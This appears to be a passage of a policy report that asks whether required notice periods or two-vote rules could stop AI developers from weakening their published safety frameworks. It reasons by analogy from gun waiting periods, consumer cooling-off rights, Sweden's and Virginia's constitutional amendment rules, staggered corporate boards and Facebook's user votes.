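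The office may not need a new law to require developers to publish changes 90 days before they take effect. The RAISE Act already allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency, including a requirement that developers send the office their frameworks, and it could try to use that power. Developers would probably object that a 90-day rule goes beyond publication because it restricts what they do during that period.

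Federal policy could undo much of this. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and his national policy framework calls for overriding state laws on AI development (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Anthropic has proposed a federal transparency law to Congress, but the five main elements it lists don't include advance notice of framework changes. If Congress replaced the state laws without keeping the requirement that companies follow their own frameworks, a notice period in a company's framework would become a voluntary promise again.

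## When can waiting alone change a decision?

A developer that bound itself to 90 days' notice could still loosen its framework on day 91, so the delay matters only if something changes in the meantime. With time alone, the developer might stop wanting to loosen the framework, or the private information behind the proposal might go out of date. Other changes depend on people. New directors might take over the decision, customers and staff might protect themselves or leave, and critics or a public authority might step in.

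### Five ways a delay can matter

A delay can stop someone from acting on a temporary urge. Someone who is furious tonight may feel differently on Thursday, so a rule that makes them wait until Thursday can prevent something they would regret. The delay doesn't need publicity to work. But if the urge outlasts the wait, the person will act on it then.

A delay can also remove the advantage of private information. An executive who must commit to a share sale months ahead gains little from what she knows today, provided the market learns it before the sale and she can't cancel once she learns more. But a developer that knows before anyone else that a model has failed a safety test would still have a reason to loosen its policy after publishing the result, because the old policy would block the launch.

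If new people take over during the wait, they may reject what their predecessors wanted. This can happen only if the rule requires a second decision, enough of the decision-makers change, and the newcomers don't owe their positions to the people who made the proposal. Constitutions that require an election between two votes try to meet these conditions, but a company board whose members all stay on fails the second.

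People who relied on the old rule can use the waiting period to protect themselves. Customers can switch to another supplier and staff can look for other jobs, if they hear about the change, understand it and have somewhere to go. This may reduce the harm without changing the decision, but it doesn't help people who can't leave. If a model has weak safeguards against biological weapons, for example, people who aren't customers could be killed by such a weapon and can't protect themselves by switching suppliers.

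Finally, a wait can give outsiders time to organise against the change, or an authority time to block it. Critics need public notice, enough public attention to sustain their campaign and a way to put pressure on the company. An authority needs the legal power to act and enough staff to examine the proposal before the wait ends.

### A small model of waiting

Suppose loosening a rule is worth b dollars a day to a developer for W days. The gain might end when a rival catches up, or when the developer finishes the safeguards that the old rule required and no longer needs the looser one. If the developer must wait T days before using the looser rule, its remaining gain is:

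b × max(0, W − T)

The "max" means the gain can't fall below zero. If the loosening brings in $10 million a day for 40 days, it is worth $400 million with no wait. A 30-day wait leaves ten days of gains, worth $100 million, and a 60-day wait leaves none.

A wait shorter than W can still stop a change, because loosening a policy has costs of its own, such as bad press and resignations. If these came to $150 million, the developer would drop the change under a 30-day rule, since the $100 million it would still gain from the change wouldn't cover them. Any wait of more than 25 days would be enough. If critics can raise these costs, an even shorter wait will do.

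Other gains, such as a lead over competitors, fade gradually. If the value halves every h days, the share left after T days is 2^(−T/h). With a half-life of 30 days, the value halves three times during a 90-day wait, so a gain worth $400 million at the start would be worth $50 million by the end.

| Gain from loosening | Left after 30 days | Left after 60 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
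| $10 million a day for 40 days | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Value that halves every 30 days | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| $10 million a day for five years | 98% | 97% | 95% |

The bottom row shows a case in which the delay would not change the decision. A developer that permanently drops an expensive kind of testing may save money on every model it releases for years. A 90-day wait would cost it $900 million, more than twice the value of the 40-day gain, but it would still expect to gain more than $17 billion, so it would go ahead. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause looks closer to this case than to a change made for one launch.

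A delay also fails against a developer that plans ahead. If the developer gives notice L days before it needs the looser rule, it loses only T − L days, or none if L is at least T. Under a 60-day rule, a developer that gave notice 40 days early would lose 20 days and keep $200 million of the original $400 million. With 60 days' notice, it would keep the full amount. Developers usually plan big launches months ahead, and a cautious one could give notice of a looser rule in case it needs one. The delay would then hold up the developer only when it hadn't foreseen the need, such as after an unexpectedly alarming test result, although the public would still benefit from the earlier warning.

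The same arithmetic applies to good changes. If loosening a policy corrects a mistake and makes everyone better off each day, a 90-day wait loses 90 days of that benefit.

### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, and he blocks their ears with wax. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment, which means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly.

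Delay is a milder form of precommitment. Elster, in *Explaining social behavior*, writes that emotions tend to have a "short half-life", so almost any obstacle to acting immediately might help. If anger had a half-life of one day, a five-day wait would leave about 3% of it. Governments rely on this when they make people wait before important decisions. But Elster finds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, and suggests that they may lack the means. AI developers do have the means, since they could add a waiting period to their policies in one sentence, but none of the update clauses that METR collected sets a minimum number of days.

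Many writers have applied the Ulysses story to whole societies. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), compared Ulysses with kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. Elster once similarly thought that societies could bind themselves, for example through independent central banks and regular elections. He changed his mind partly because of a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster calls Seip's remark too stark but closer to the truth than his own old view.

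In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster argues that the people who write a restriction are often not the people it restricts. For example, the French constitution of 1791 prohibited the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without the legislature's permission, and the king had no part in that decision. Similarly, a 51% majority that expects to lose support can vote to require 67% for any reversal, which binds its opponents.

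An AI company might likewise adopt a notice period because safety staff want to restrain the chief executive, or because this year's board distrusts next year's. Elster separates what a restriction achieves from why people adopted it, so the rule could still do some good. But those who never wanted it will probably try to repeal it.

His other reason is that, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, nobody outside a society can hold it to its commitments. A person who inherits money, by contrast, can put it into a certificate that she can't cash for a year, and the bank will hold her to it. This objection is weaker for a company, because courts and regulators are outside it. But they could probably enforce a notice period only if it were in the developer's statutory framework. If it were in a voluntary policy, the board that made the promise could also release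 itself from it.

It can also be hard to know whether to respect the earlier decision or the later one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in the story because everyone knows what the Sirens do. A company that drops an old promise may be giving in to temptation or may have learned something. Anthropic probably had learned something when it lengthened the interval between its model assessments in 2024.

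A delay avoids having to choose between a company's earlier and later decisions, because the later one takes effect if the company still wants the change after the wait. Under Bulgaria's constitution, as Elster describes it, persistence can partly make up for a smaller majority. An amendment normally needs the support of three quarters of all members of parliament, in three votes on different days. If it gets more than two thirds but less than three quarters, its supporters can bring it back two to five months later, and two thirds is then enough. But when money is at stake, persistence is only weak evidence that a change is wise, because a company can keep wanting a profitable but mistaken change for years.

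### Handgun buyers who have to wait

Some of the best-known evidence that waiting alone can work comes from American gun laws. The idea is that a person in a rage or a suicidal crisis may calm down before they can collect a gun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change to state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. Counting Washington, D.C. as a state, 44 states had a waiting period at some point, typically of two to seven days. The paper compares changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes elsewhere over the same years, adjusting for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age.

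They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 a year in an average state. Other homicides didn't change significantly, so would-be killers don't seem to have switched to other weapons. They also estimated that gun suicides fell by 7–11%, but this result didn't hold up when they allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend.

States that choose to adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in other ways, so Luca and colleagues also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law. From February 1994 to November 1998, it imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that would otherwise have had none. They again found about 17% fewer gun homicides. The Act also introduced background checks, and the researchers tried to separate their effect from that of the wait. They couldn't account for everything that might have changed differently from state to state,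 such as policing tactics or drug use.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a later analysis, found a much smaller effect. It estimated that the rate of gun homicides with a waiting period was 0.99 times the rate without one. The 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 1.14, or from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the earlier estimate of a 17% fall. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the later one measures effects from the fifth year after a law began and the Brady waits lasted less than five years.

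Other researchers emphasize the effect on suicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* calls the evidence on homicides limited but reports that waiting periods may reduce firearm suicides, and *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" that they do. Short waits seem likely to prevent some impulsive deaths, but the 17% figure is far from settled.

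### Buyers who could cancel but don't

Consumer law uses delay differently. In the United States, people who buy from door-to-door sellers, and many who hire home improvement contractors, have three days to cancel. Lawmakers hoped buyers would recover from a high-pressure sales pitch and back out of bad deals.

Few customers cancel during a cooling-off period. Research assistants for Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) called 1,875 businesses in 2010 and got answers from 200, mostly home improvement contractors and some gyms. Of these, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of that group said no customer ever cancelled within three days, and nearly three quarters put the rate at 2% or less.

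These are sellers' estimates, from the roughly 10% of businesses that agreed to answer, and the survey included no pure door-to-door sellers. But two earlier surveys, which the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 1981, also suggest that few buyers cancel. In one, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. In the other, which questioned more than 1,400 consumers, no buyer had used the rule.

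Some buyers don't cancel because they don't know they can. In Sovern's survey, 53% of sellers who gave only written notice had never had a cancellation, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers aloud that they could cancel. But about 80% of the buyers in the 1981 consumer survey said they had known of the right to cancel before agreeing to buy, and most were happy with their purchases.

Timing probably matters too. About 82% of those buyers received their goods after the three days were over, so they had little chance to discover a problem in time. Sovern told the press that people often don't realise they want to cancel until it is too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). Likewise, staff and customers might not understand what a looser AI policy allows until the company releases a model under it.

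Lengthening the period may not help much. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that buyers with a cooling-off period stuck with their choice even when they considered the alternative better. According to the Consumer Action Law Centre's copy of the article, his earlier research on in-home sales of educational software found that buyers were very unlikely to cancel even when they had ten days to do so.

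Cancellation rights may help customers even if few use them, because sellers who know that customers can back out may offer better deals. Sovern raises this possibility in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), and some state officials in the early 1970s reported sharp drops in complaints after their states adopted such laws. In his 2014 article, though, Sovern doubts that sellers would change their behaviour for fear of a right that almost nobody uses. More than four fifths of the sellers who answered his question on cost said that the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

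The gun laws and the cancellation rights differ in what happens if nobody does anything. An angry gun buyer has time to calm down without taking any action, because he doesn't get the gun until the wait is over, whereas a customer with second thoughts has to cancel or the sale stands. A notice period for AI policies resembles both, because the developer can't use the looser rule during the wait, but the rule then takes effect automatically unless someone prevents it.

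Harrison found that around 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. A company could copy this by requiring its board to confirm any proposal to weaken its AI safety policy when the waiting period ends. Without that confirmation, the proposal would lapse.

### Is a loosening an impulse or a plan?

Angry gun buyers and tired homeowners are only loose comparisons for companies. A decision to weaken a safety policy is usually more like a plan than an impulse, since somebody has to draft the new text and several people have to approve it. The main argument for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had been available for years. Executives who have been through this process are unlikely to change their minds just because they have to wait a week.

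Some decisions to loosen a policy may be more impulsive. A rival's surprise release could panic a leadership team into dropping a safeguard that it would have kept a few days later. A short cooling-off period might prevent that with little downside. The waits in the gun studies were also short, mostly a week or less. A 90-day wait is much longer than anyone needs to calm down, so supporters have to justify it by what other people could do in that time or by how much it would reduce the company's gain from loosening the policy.

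A gun buyer's anger can fade while he waits, but a developer's wish to release a finished model may grow, because the wait keeps the model off the market. That pressure to launch ends when a competitor makes the model obsolete or the developer meets the old standard. If the missing safeguards need three more months of work, a one-week wait won't change much, but a three-month wait could remove the need for the looser rule, provided the developer keeps working on the safeguards.

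## How have rules requiring two votes with an election between them worked?

Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. It has still amended the constitution after almost every election, and the election has rarely hindered a change that most parties wanted. In Virginia, an amendment failed under a similar rule because the legislature held its first vote too late, even though the legislature and the voters had both approved it. The Virginia case suggests that the rule can matter more when one party is in a hurry and a court will enforce it.

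### Sweden's procedure

Sweden's constitution consists of four fundamental laws. The main one, the Instrument of Government of 1974, covers parliament, the government, the courts and most rights. Ruotsi (2024), in *A Doctrinal Approach to Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, sets out the steps for changing any of them:

1. The Riksdag, Sweden's 349-member parliament, receives a proposal at least nine months before a general election, unless a committee waives this period.
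2. The Riksdag approves the proposal by a simple majority of those voting. The proposal is then pending.
3. Voters elect a new Riksdag.
4. The new Riksdag votes on exactly the same text, and a simple majority is again enough.

A third of the Riksdag, or 117 members, can force a referendum on an amendment, held on the same day as the election, if members propose it within 15 days of the first vote. The referendum can block the amendment but can't adopt it. Under *The Instrument of Government of Sweden* (Legislationline), voters reject the amendment only if most of those voting on it oppose it and the "no" votes also exceed half of all valid votes in the election. Otherwise it goes to the new Riksdag for the second vote.

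The second condition can be demanding. Suppose 6 million people cast valid votes in the election, but only 4 million vote on the amendment. If 2.5 million of them (62.5%) vote against it, the amendment still survives, because rejecting it requires more than 3 million votes. Sweden introduced this procedure in 1980 and has never held such a referendum.

### What happens at the second vote

Sweden amends its constitution very often. Between 1974 and 2003 the Riksdag changed almost half the provisions in the Instrument of Government, and the 2006 election was the first not followed by an amendment to it. Constitute's *Sweden*, a page in a database of constitutions, lists 38 years with amendments.

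Defeats at the second vote are probably rare, because almost all amendments have had much more support than they needed. Ruotsi writes that nearly all would easily have passed a two-thirds test, and that by long custom constitutional changes should have broad political backing. *Political Consensus in the Balance* (Ruotsi 2025) adds that parties traditionally dropped a reform if either the Social Democrats or the Moderates, historically the two largest parties, opposed it. An election can shift dozens of seats without threatening a proposal that both parties support.

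That makes Sweden a poor test of whether an election can stop a contested change. If politicians expect a proposal with narrow support to fail after the election, they may never hold the first vote, and the rule will have stopped the proposal without a recorded defeat. But the custom of broad agreement might have kept such proposals away even if only one vote had been required.

Seven packages of amendments were pending when Swedes voted on September 13, 2026, according to the Riksdag's pre-election voter information (Riksdag, 2026). The new Riksdag had approved at least four of them by mid-November. Three passed on November 4 (Karpmyr, 2026, *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*), and a fourth passed a week later.

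| Amendment | First vote | Second vote | Time between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to dismiss parliamentary ombudsmen | June 2023 | November 4, 2026 | About 41 months |
| Clearer ban on Holocaust denial in the press | May 2024 | November 4, 2026 | About 30 months |
| Harder to amend the constitution, more independent courts | October 1, 2025 | November 4, 2026 | 13 months |
| Right to abortion, limits on citizenship and association | May 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | Under 6 months |

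The election had produced no clear winner, and the parties were still trying to form a government when these votes took place, as UA.News' *Sweden approves citizenship amendment for dual nationals* describes. The amendments passed anyway, evidently because enough parties on both sides agreed with them.

The table also shows how much the wait can vary under a single rule. The change concerning ombudsmen waited seven times as long as the abortion package because the Riksdag held the first vote earlier in its term. Nothing suggests that the difference reflected how important or dangerous the changes were. Parties that want a quick change can hold the first vote shortly before an election, as they did in 2022 with an amendment allowing tighter limits on organisations involved in terrorism. According to the Riksdag's *Greater possibility to restrict freedom of association for groups involved in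 terrorism* (2022), the first vote took place on April 6 and the amendment took effect on January 1, 2023, less than nine months later.

An AI developer could exploit the same weakness if its framework required one board vote before an annual meeting and another after it. It could hold the first vote a week before the meeting and the second a week after. A rule that requires an event between two votes therefore also needs to set a minimum number of days between them.

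### Voting on identical text

The newly elected Riksdag can adopt or reject a pending amendment but can't edit it. This prevents anyone from showing voters a mild proposal before the election and adopting a harsher one afterwards. Without a similar rule, a company could publish a modest loosening of its safety policy, wait 90 days and then adopt a more drastic version.

The disadvantage is that members face an all-or-nothing choice. The package that passed on November 11, by 292 votes to 51, added a right to abortion to the constitution. It also allowed laws that take Swedish citizenship from some dual nationals and laws that restrict freedom of association for criminal groups. The Left Party and the Greens supported the right to abortion but objected to the other two parts. They couldn't vote on the parts separately, so they voted against the whole package, according to Albeu's *Sweden enshrines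 the right to abortion in its constitution*.

Members can avoid this problem by splitting a package before the first vote. When the government proposed new rules for the courts together with a stricter amendment procedure, Ruotsi pointed out that a split would let the next Riksdag accept one part and reject the other. The Riksdag kept them together, so after the first vote an opponent of the amendment procedure could block it only by also blocking the protection for judges.

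The rule also makes mistakes slow to correct. If critics find a drafting error during the wait, the new Riksdag must either adopt the flawed text or reject it, start again and wait for another election. A company that had to keep its text identical in both votes would face the same choice, though its second wait could be much shorter.

### Sweden makes its rule stricter

Sweden's two-vote rule has become stricter. In 2020 the government appointed a committee, 2020 års grundlagskommitté, with members from all the parties in the Riksdag, to consider whether the constitution was too easy to change. Every member, including two from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, supported its report, *Förstärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2023).

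The government followed with a bill in April 2025. Under the new procedure, at least half of all 349 members (175) must support an amendment at the first vote, and at least two thirds (233) at the second. An absent member will in effect count as a "no", whereas the old rule counted only the votes cast. The first vote must also normally take place at least four months before election day, a deadline the abortion package would have missed by a week.

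Some respondents to the government's consultation wanted the higher threshold only for the provisions that protect democracy, because they worried it would block minor technical changes elsewhere. The government replied that all four fundamental laws should have equal standing, and that it would be extremely difficult to identify which provisions deserve more protection. A company that wanted a longer notice period for its most important safety promises would also have to identify them, though in a much shorter document than a constitution.

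In May 2025 the Sweden Democrats came out against the new procedure. They cited the criticism from the consultation and argued that the threshold could delay urgent reforms, such as banning criminal organisations and revoking citizenship. They also claimed that the threshold would in practice give the Social Democrats a veto, according to *SD kräver folkomröstning om grundlagsändringen*, an article in the partisan outlet Fria Tider.

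The veto claim is too strong on the current numbers, because the Social Democrats have 99 members and the other 250 could still provide the 233 votes needed to pass an amendment. But the Social Democrats could block one with 18 more votes, and the Left Party alone could supply those. The threshold would have made no difference in the case that worried the Sweden Democrats, since the package on citizenship and criminal groups got 59 more votes than the new rule will require.

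The Riksdag first approved the stricter procedure on October 1, 2025. The Sweden Democrats demanded a referendum, but the request got 70 of the 117 votes it needed, with 257 against, according to the Riksdag. The newly elected Riksdag gave its final approval on November 4, 2026. The Sweden Democrats cast 61 votes against, and five of the other parties cast 243 in favour, according to the party tally in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). The new procedure takes effect on April 1, 2027.

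Elster warned that a bare majority can require a larger majority for any reversal. The old Swedish procedure allowed this, since two simple majorities could have introduced the two-thirds rule. In this case, the majority that introduced it was itself at least two thirds. Lowering the threshold after April 2027 will also require two thirds.

The process also gives one example of scrutiny changing a party's position. The Sweden Democrats supported the proposal in 2023 but opposed it in 2025, citing criticism that outsiders had made during the consultation. The party may have had other motives, since a party that wants to change the constitution has an obvious reason to dislike a higher threshold. The reversal came before the first vote, and the election that followed didn't stop the amendment.

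### Do voters notice pending amendments?

In theory, the election lets voters punish parties for a pending amendment they dislike. The Conservative, a partisan outlet sympathetic to the Sweden Democrats' demand for a referendum, claims that this never happens and that most amendments pass "in a media shadow". The claim comes from an opinion piece that doesn't measure press coverage, but there are good reasons to think it is broadly right.

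The election between the two votes also decides who governs Sweden. Someone who cares most about taxes or crime is unlikely to change parties over the rules for dismissing an ombudsman. In 2026, voters would also have had to weigh seven packages of amendments at once, and someone who liked three and disliked four would probably not have found a party that agreed on all seven. When nearly every party supports an amendment, voting for a different party does little to stop it.

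In a general election, Swedish voters can't express a view on one constitutional amendment without also choosing a government. Better information probably wouldn't solve this, because the Riksdag has had a policy since 1976 of publishing an account of the pending amendments before each election. A referendum would let voters decide on an amendment separately, but a third of the Riksdag has to support holding one.

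Even if voters had other issues in mind, the election still replaces some of the people who decide, which could defeat a proposal that had passed by a few votes. That defeat would be partly accidental, because voters wouldn't have chosen the new members for their views on the proposal.

### The Virginia amendment that passed too late

Virginia's legislature must pass a constitutional amendment in two separate sessions, with an election for its lower house, the House of Delegates, in between. The amendment then goes to a referendum. Justice D. Arthur Kelsey of the state's Supreme Court described this as giving voters "two opportunities", one indirect and one direct, in an opinion quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Virginia’s high court strikes down Democrats’ ‘10-1’ map*.

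In 2025 the Democrats who controlled Virginia's General Assembly wanted to redraw the state's US House districts before the November 2026 elections. Republicans were redrawing districts in other states, after President Trump had asked Texas politicians to help his party in those elections. Virginia's constitution left redistricting to a bipartisan commission, so the Democrats needed to amend it. Their proposed map could have given them ten of the state's eleven seats, up from six.

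Virginia voters had very little time to consider the redistricting amendment before the 2025 House of Delegates election, because early voting had already begun when the General Assembly first passed it. The Assembly passed it again after the election and put it to a referendum on April 21, 2026. About 51.7% of voters approved it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting plan*.

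On May 8 the Supreme Court of Virginia threw out the result by four to three. The majority held that the General Assembly had violated the requirement for an election between its two votes, because the 2025 election was already under way when it first passed the amendment. The violation "irreparably undermines the integrity of the resulting referendum vote", Kelsey wrote, as quoted in WBOC's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting referendum* (2026). The court ordered the state to keep its 2021 map for the 2026 elections. Virginia's attorney general condemned the ruling and said he was considering further legal steps.

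The judges disagreed about what counts as an election. The three dissenters defined it as Election Day alone, according to Shore Daily News' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down Redistricting Referendum* (2026). Under that definition, the House election fell between the two votes, because the first vote came before Election Day. Chief Justice Cleo Powell objected that the majority's definition had a clear end but no clear beginning. She added that the majority hadn't explained how its definition dealt with the gap between the end of early voting, on the Saturday before Election Day, and Election Day itself.

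Powell had a point about certainty, because legislators need to know the deadline before they vote. But her reading would let them hold the first vote the day before Election Day, when many people would already have voted and the rest would have one evening to find out about it. The majority's reading better fits the rule's purpose, which is to let voters consider the amendment when they choose their delegates. A fixed deadline some weeks before voting began would have met both concerns.

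The same problem could arise with AI policies, since the American state laws also leave some doubt about when their 30 days begin.

Campaigners had spent nearly $100 million on advertising and more than three million people had voted before the court found that the process had gone wrong at the first step. If a court or an official had checked the timing straight after the General Assembly's first vote, the Democrats would have known that they had to wait for another House election, and the invalid referendum would not have taken place.

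Opponents of another Virginia amendment, on abortion, have made a similar argument. In October 2026 they asked the state's appeals court to invalidate it, claiming that legislators hadn't followed the proper procedure before sending it to voters (DeLaura, 2026, *Virginia abortion amendment faces legal challenge, even if voters approve it*). A detailed procedure gives opponents more chances to win in court, even if their real objection is to the amendment itself.

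Ruotsi argues that a Swedish court could also refuse to apply an amendment that the Riksdag had adopted in a single vote, but no court has had to decide the question. In Virginia, there was a real prospect that courts would enforce the two-vote rule, and the amendment failed even though its supporters had won every vote.

### What the election adds and what the supermajority adds

Some countries also require a larger majority at the second vote. In the Netherlands, parliament passes an amendment by a simple majority, voters elect a new lower house, and both chambers must then approve the amendment by two thirds. Sweden will have a similar system from April 2027, although it has only one chamber. A defeat at the second vote is hard to interpret under these rules, because the amendment may have failed without anyone changing their mind.

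Take a parliament with 349 members, all of whom vote. The table compares Sweden's old and new rules for an imaginary amendment.

| Supporters before the election | Supporters after the election | Two simple majorities | Simple majority, then two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 190 | Passes | Fails |
| 190 | 170 | Fails | Fails |
| 190 | 240 | Passes | Passes |
| 240 | 235 | Passes | Passes |

In the first row, the election changed nothing, and the higher threshold alone defeated the amendment. A parliament could get the same result without an election by requiring two thirds in the first vote. In the second row, the election defeated the amendment by removing 20 of its supporters. The table therefore shows two defeats under the stricter rule, but only the second is evidence that the election mattered.

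The third row shows that a delay can help good changes as well as stop bad ones. The amendment starts with less than two-thirds support, so an immediate two-thirds vote would have defeated it. The two-stage rule gives its supporters time to persuade others or win seats, and the amendment gains support and passes.

The threshold probably also affects what people propose. Supporters who know they will need 233 votes after the election have a reason to negotiate with other parties before the first vote, and they may drop provisions that those parties dislike. Swedish parties already do this by custom. A notice period without a second vote gives a company no such reason to negotiate.

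### Do harder procedures mean fewer amendments?

Political scientists disagree about whether the formal difficulty of amending a constitution affects how often countries do it. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argue that a country's habits, which they call its amendment culture, matter more. They estimate those habits from how often the country amended its previous constitution. George Tsebelis scores each procedure by which bodies must agree and how large a majority each needs, and finds that harder procedures go with fewer amendments.

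Sweden's record partly supports both sides. Its procedure is fairly easy and it amends its constitution often, as Tsebelis would expect. But the Riksdag, by habit, usually gathers far more votes than the procedure requires. Ruotsi also attributes the high rate partly to a belief that the text should stay up to date and reflect what happens in practice, so Swedes formally amend provisions that judges elsewhere might reinterpret. The number of amendments is therefore a poor measure of how much a country's constitution has really changed.

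Both methods also make it hard to separate cause from effect. A country that wants to amend its constitution often may choose an easy procedure for that reason, and the frequent amendments are then attributed to the procedure. The amendment rate of an earlier constitution may reflect that constitution's rules as much as the country's culture. Since many countries combine elections, larger majorities and referendums, comparisons between them can't easily isolate the effect of the election.

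Sweden will move from an easy amendment rule to a harder one in 2027, which will allow a before-and-after comparison within one country. But if nearly all its amendments already have two-thirds support, the number may hardly fall, and that wouldn't prove that thresholds don't matter. The new rule is mainly a safeguard against a future majority that ignores the custom of broad agreement, so its value will depend on whether such a majority ever appears.

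## What could take the place of the election inside a company?

A company that copied Sweden's two votes without the election between them would usually be asking the same people the same question twice. It would need another way to replace some of the voters between the two votes, without letting the policy's supporters choose the replacements.

Say a developer's board has seven directors and approves a looser safety policy by five votes to two. The policy fails at the second vote only if at least two of its five supporters change their minds or are replaced by opponents. The outcome also depends on who picks the directors, because people whose wealth depends on the next launch may choose directors who are even keener to loosen the policy.

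### Boards that take two elections to replace

Some companies already make a change of control depend on two elections about a year apart. They have staggered boards, where directors serve three-year terms and shareholders elect about a third of them each year. On a board of nine, three seats come up at each annual meeting, so anyone who wants a majority of five has to win seats at two meetings.

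Staggered boards matter most in a hostile takeover, when a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. The board can block the bidder with a "poison pill", a plan that lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if anyone acquires too many without the board's approval. The bidder's best way around the pill is to get its own candidates elected, because a friendly board can cancel it. If every seat is up for election each year, the bidder needs to win only once, but with a staggered board it has to win at two meetings in a row and keep its offer open in between.

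Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if a bidder couldn't easily get around it, for example by adding seats or removing directors early. No hostile bidder in those five years won a ballot-box victory against an effective staggered board. The researchers estimated the following outcomes for an average target:

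| Outcome | Without an effective staggered board | With one |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays independent | 34% | 61% |
| The first bidder buys it | 34% | 14% |
| A friendlier buyer steps in | 32% | 25% |

Waiting is expensive for a bidder because it has to keep its financing in place and the target's price may rise. But these figures don't show that waiting alone stops takeovers. Bebchuk and colleagues attribute the effect to both the delay and the need to win two elections. The target's board could also keep refusing to cancel the poison pill during the delay, which is closer to a veto than to a waiting period.

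The study also started an argument about whether stopping takeovers is a good thing. It estimated that effective staggered boards reduced returns for shareholders in targets of hostile bids by 8–10%. Gordon replied in *Takeover defenses work. Is that such a bad thing?*, asking sarcastically whether anyone should be shocked that takeover defences work. A two-vote rule for safety policies would face the same dispute, since counting the weakening changes it blocked wouldn't show how many of them were mistakes.

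A staggered board would be a poor substitute for an election because it protects the sitting directors. That protection helps them resist a takeover by an outsider, but when a developer loosens its safety policy, the sitting directors are the ones who want the change. On a staggered board of nine, six of them would still be in office after the next annual meeting, enough to pass the policy again on their own. A company that wanted a real second decision would have to put every seat up for election between the two votes.

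### An attempt to shorten the year

In 2010 the industrial gas company Air Products was trying to buy a competitor, Airgas, whose staggered board had nine members. On September 15, Airgas shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates. Air Products needed two more seats for a majority and didn't want to wait another year for them, so it had also proposed a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January 2011, four months later. The bylaw passed with 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote.

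Airgas sued, arguing that the bylaw conflicted with its charter. The charter required 67% of the voting power to change the staggered board, according to the court's opinion in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products*, and the bylaw would cut the sitting directors' terms by eight months. A lower court sided with Air Products. The law firm Gibson Dunn explained that this ruling would have let the bidder replace a majority of the board within four months.

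The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on November 23. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Airgas* (Brady, 2010), the court held that the bylaw "impermissibly shortens" the directors' three-year terms. The court considered this equivalent to removing directors without cause, which also required a supermajority.

Companies with staggered boards tend to have lower market values, but an old criticism of this research is that struggling companies may be more likely to have such boards. Researchers could test this because the two rulings came only weeks apart and had opposite outcomes. In *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang compared how the rulings affected share prices. Their results suggest that investors thought staggered boards lowered a company's value.

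Air Products accepted that it needed two elections but tried to hold them closer together. An AI developer could do the same more easily, because its own board would normally set the date of the annual meeting and wouldn't need shareholders to pass a bylaw. Airgas won because its charter protected the directors' terms. A board can amend its own safety policy by an ordinary vote, so to get similar protection, a developer would have to put the two-vote rule, including its minimum interval, in its charter.

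### When Facebook's users could vote

Facebook made its users the electorate. In 2009 it withdrew changes to its terms of service after 150,000 users formed a protest group, and it then gave users a vote on future changes. If a proposal drew more than 7,000 comments, Facebook had to put it to a vote of all users, and the result bound the company only if at least 30% of them took part.

In Facebook's first vote, in 2009, the 30% threshold meant about 60 million people. Far fewer voted, and the new terms went ahead. Facebook promised to lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, which also quoted researchers who dismissed the vote as "democracy theatre". The threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when fewer than 350,000 of more than 900 million users voted, or about 0.04%, by the count in Benton's *Facebook Holds a Vote and Turnout is Low*.

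Later in 2012, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. The same set of changes allowed it to combine users' personal information with data from Instagram, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that urged users to vote against the changes. Voting ran from December 3 to 10 (Silicon Republic, *Facebook site governance vote closes, announcement on changes to follow*, 2012).

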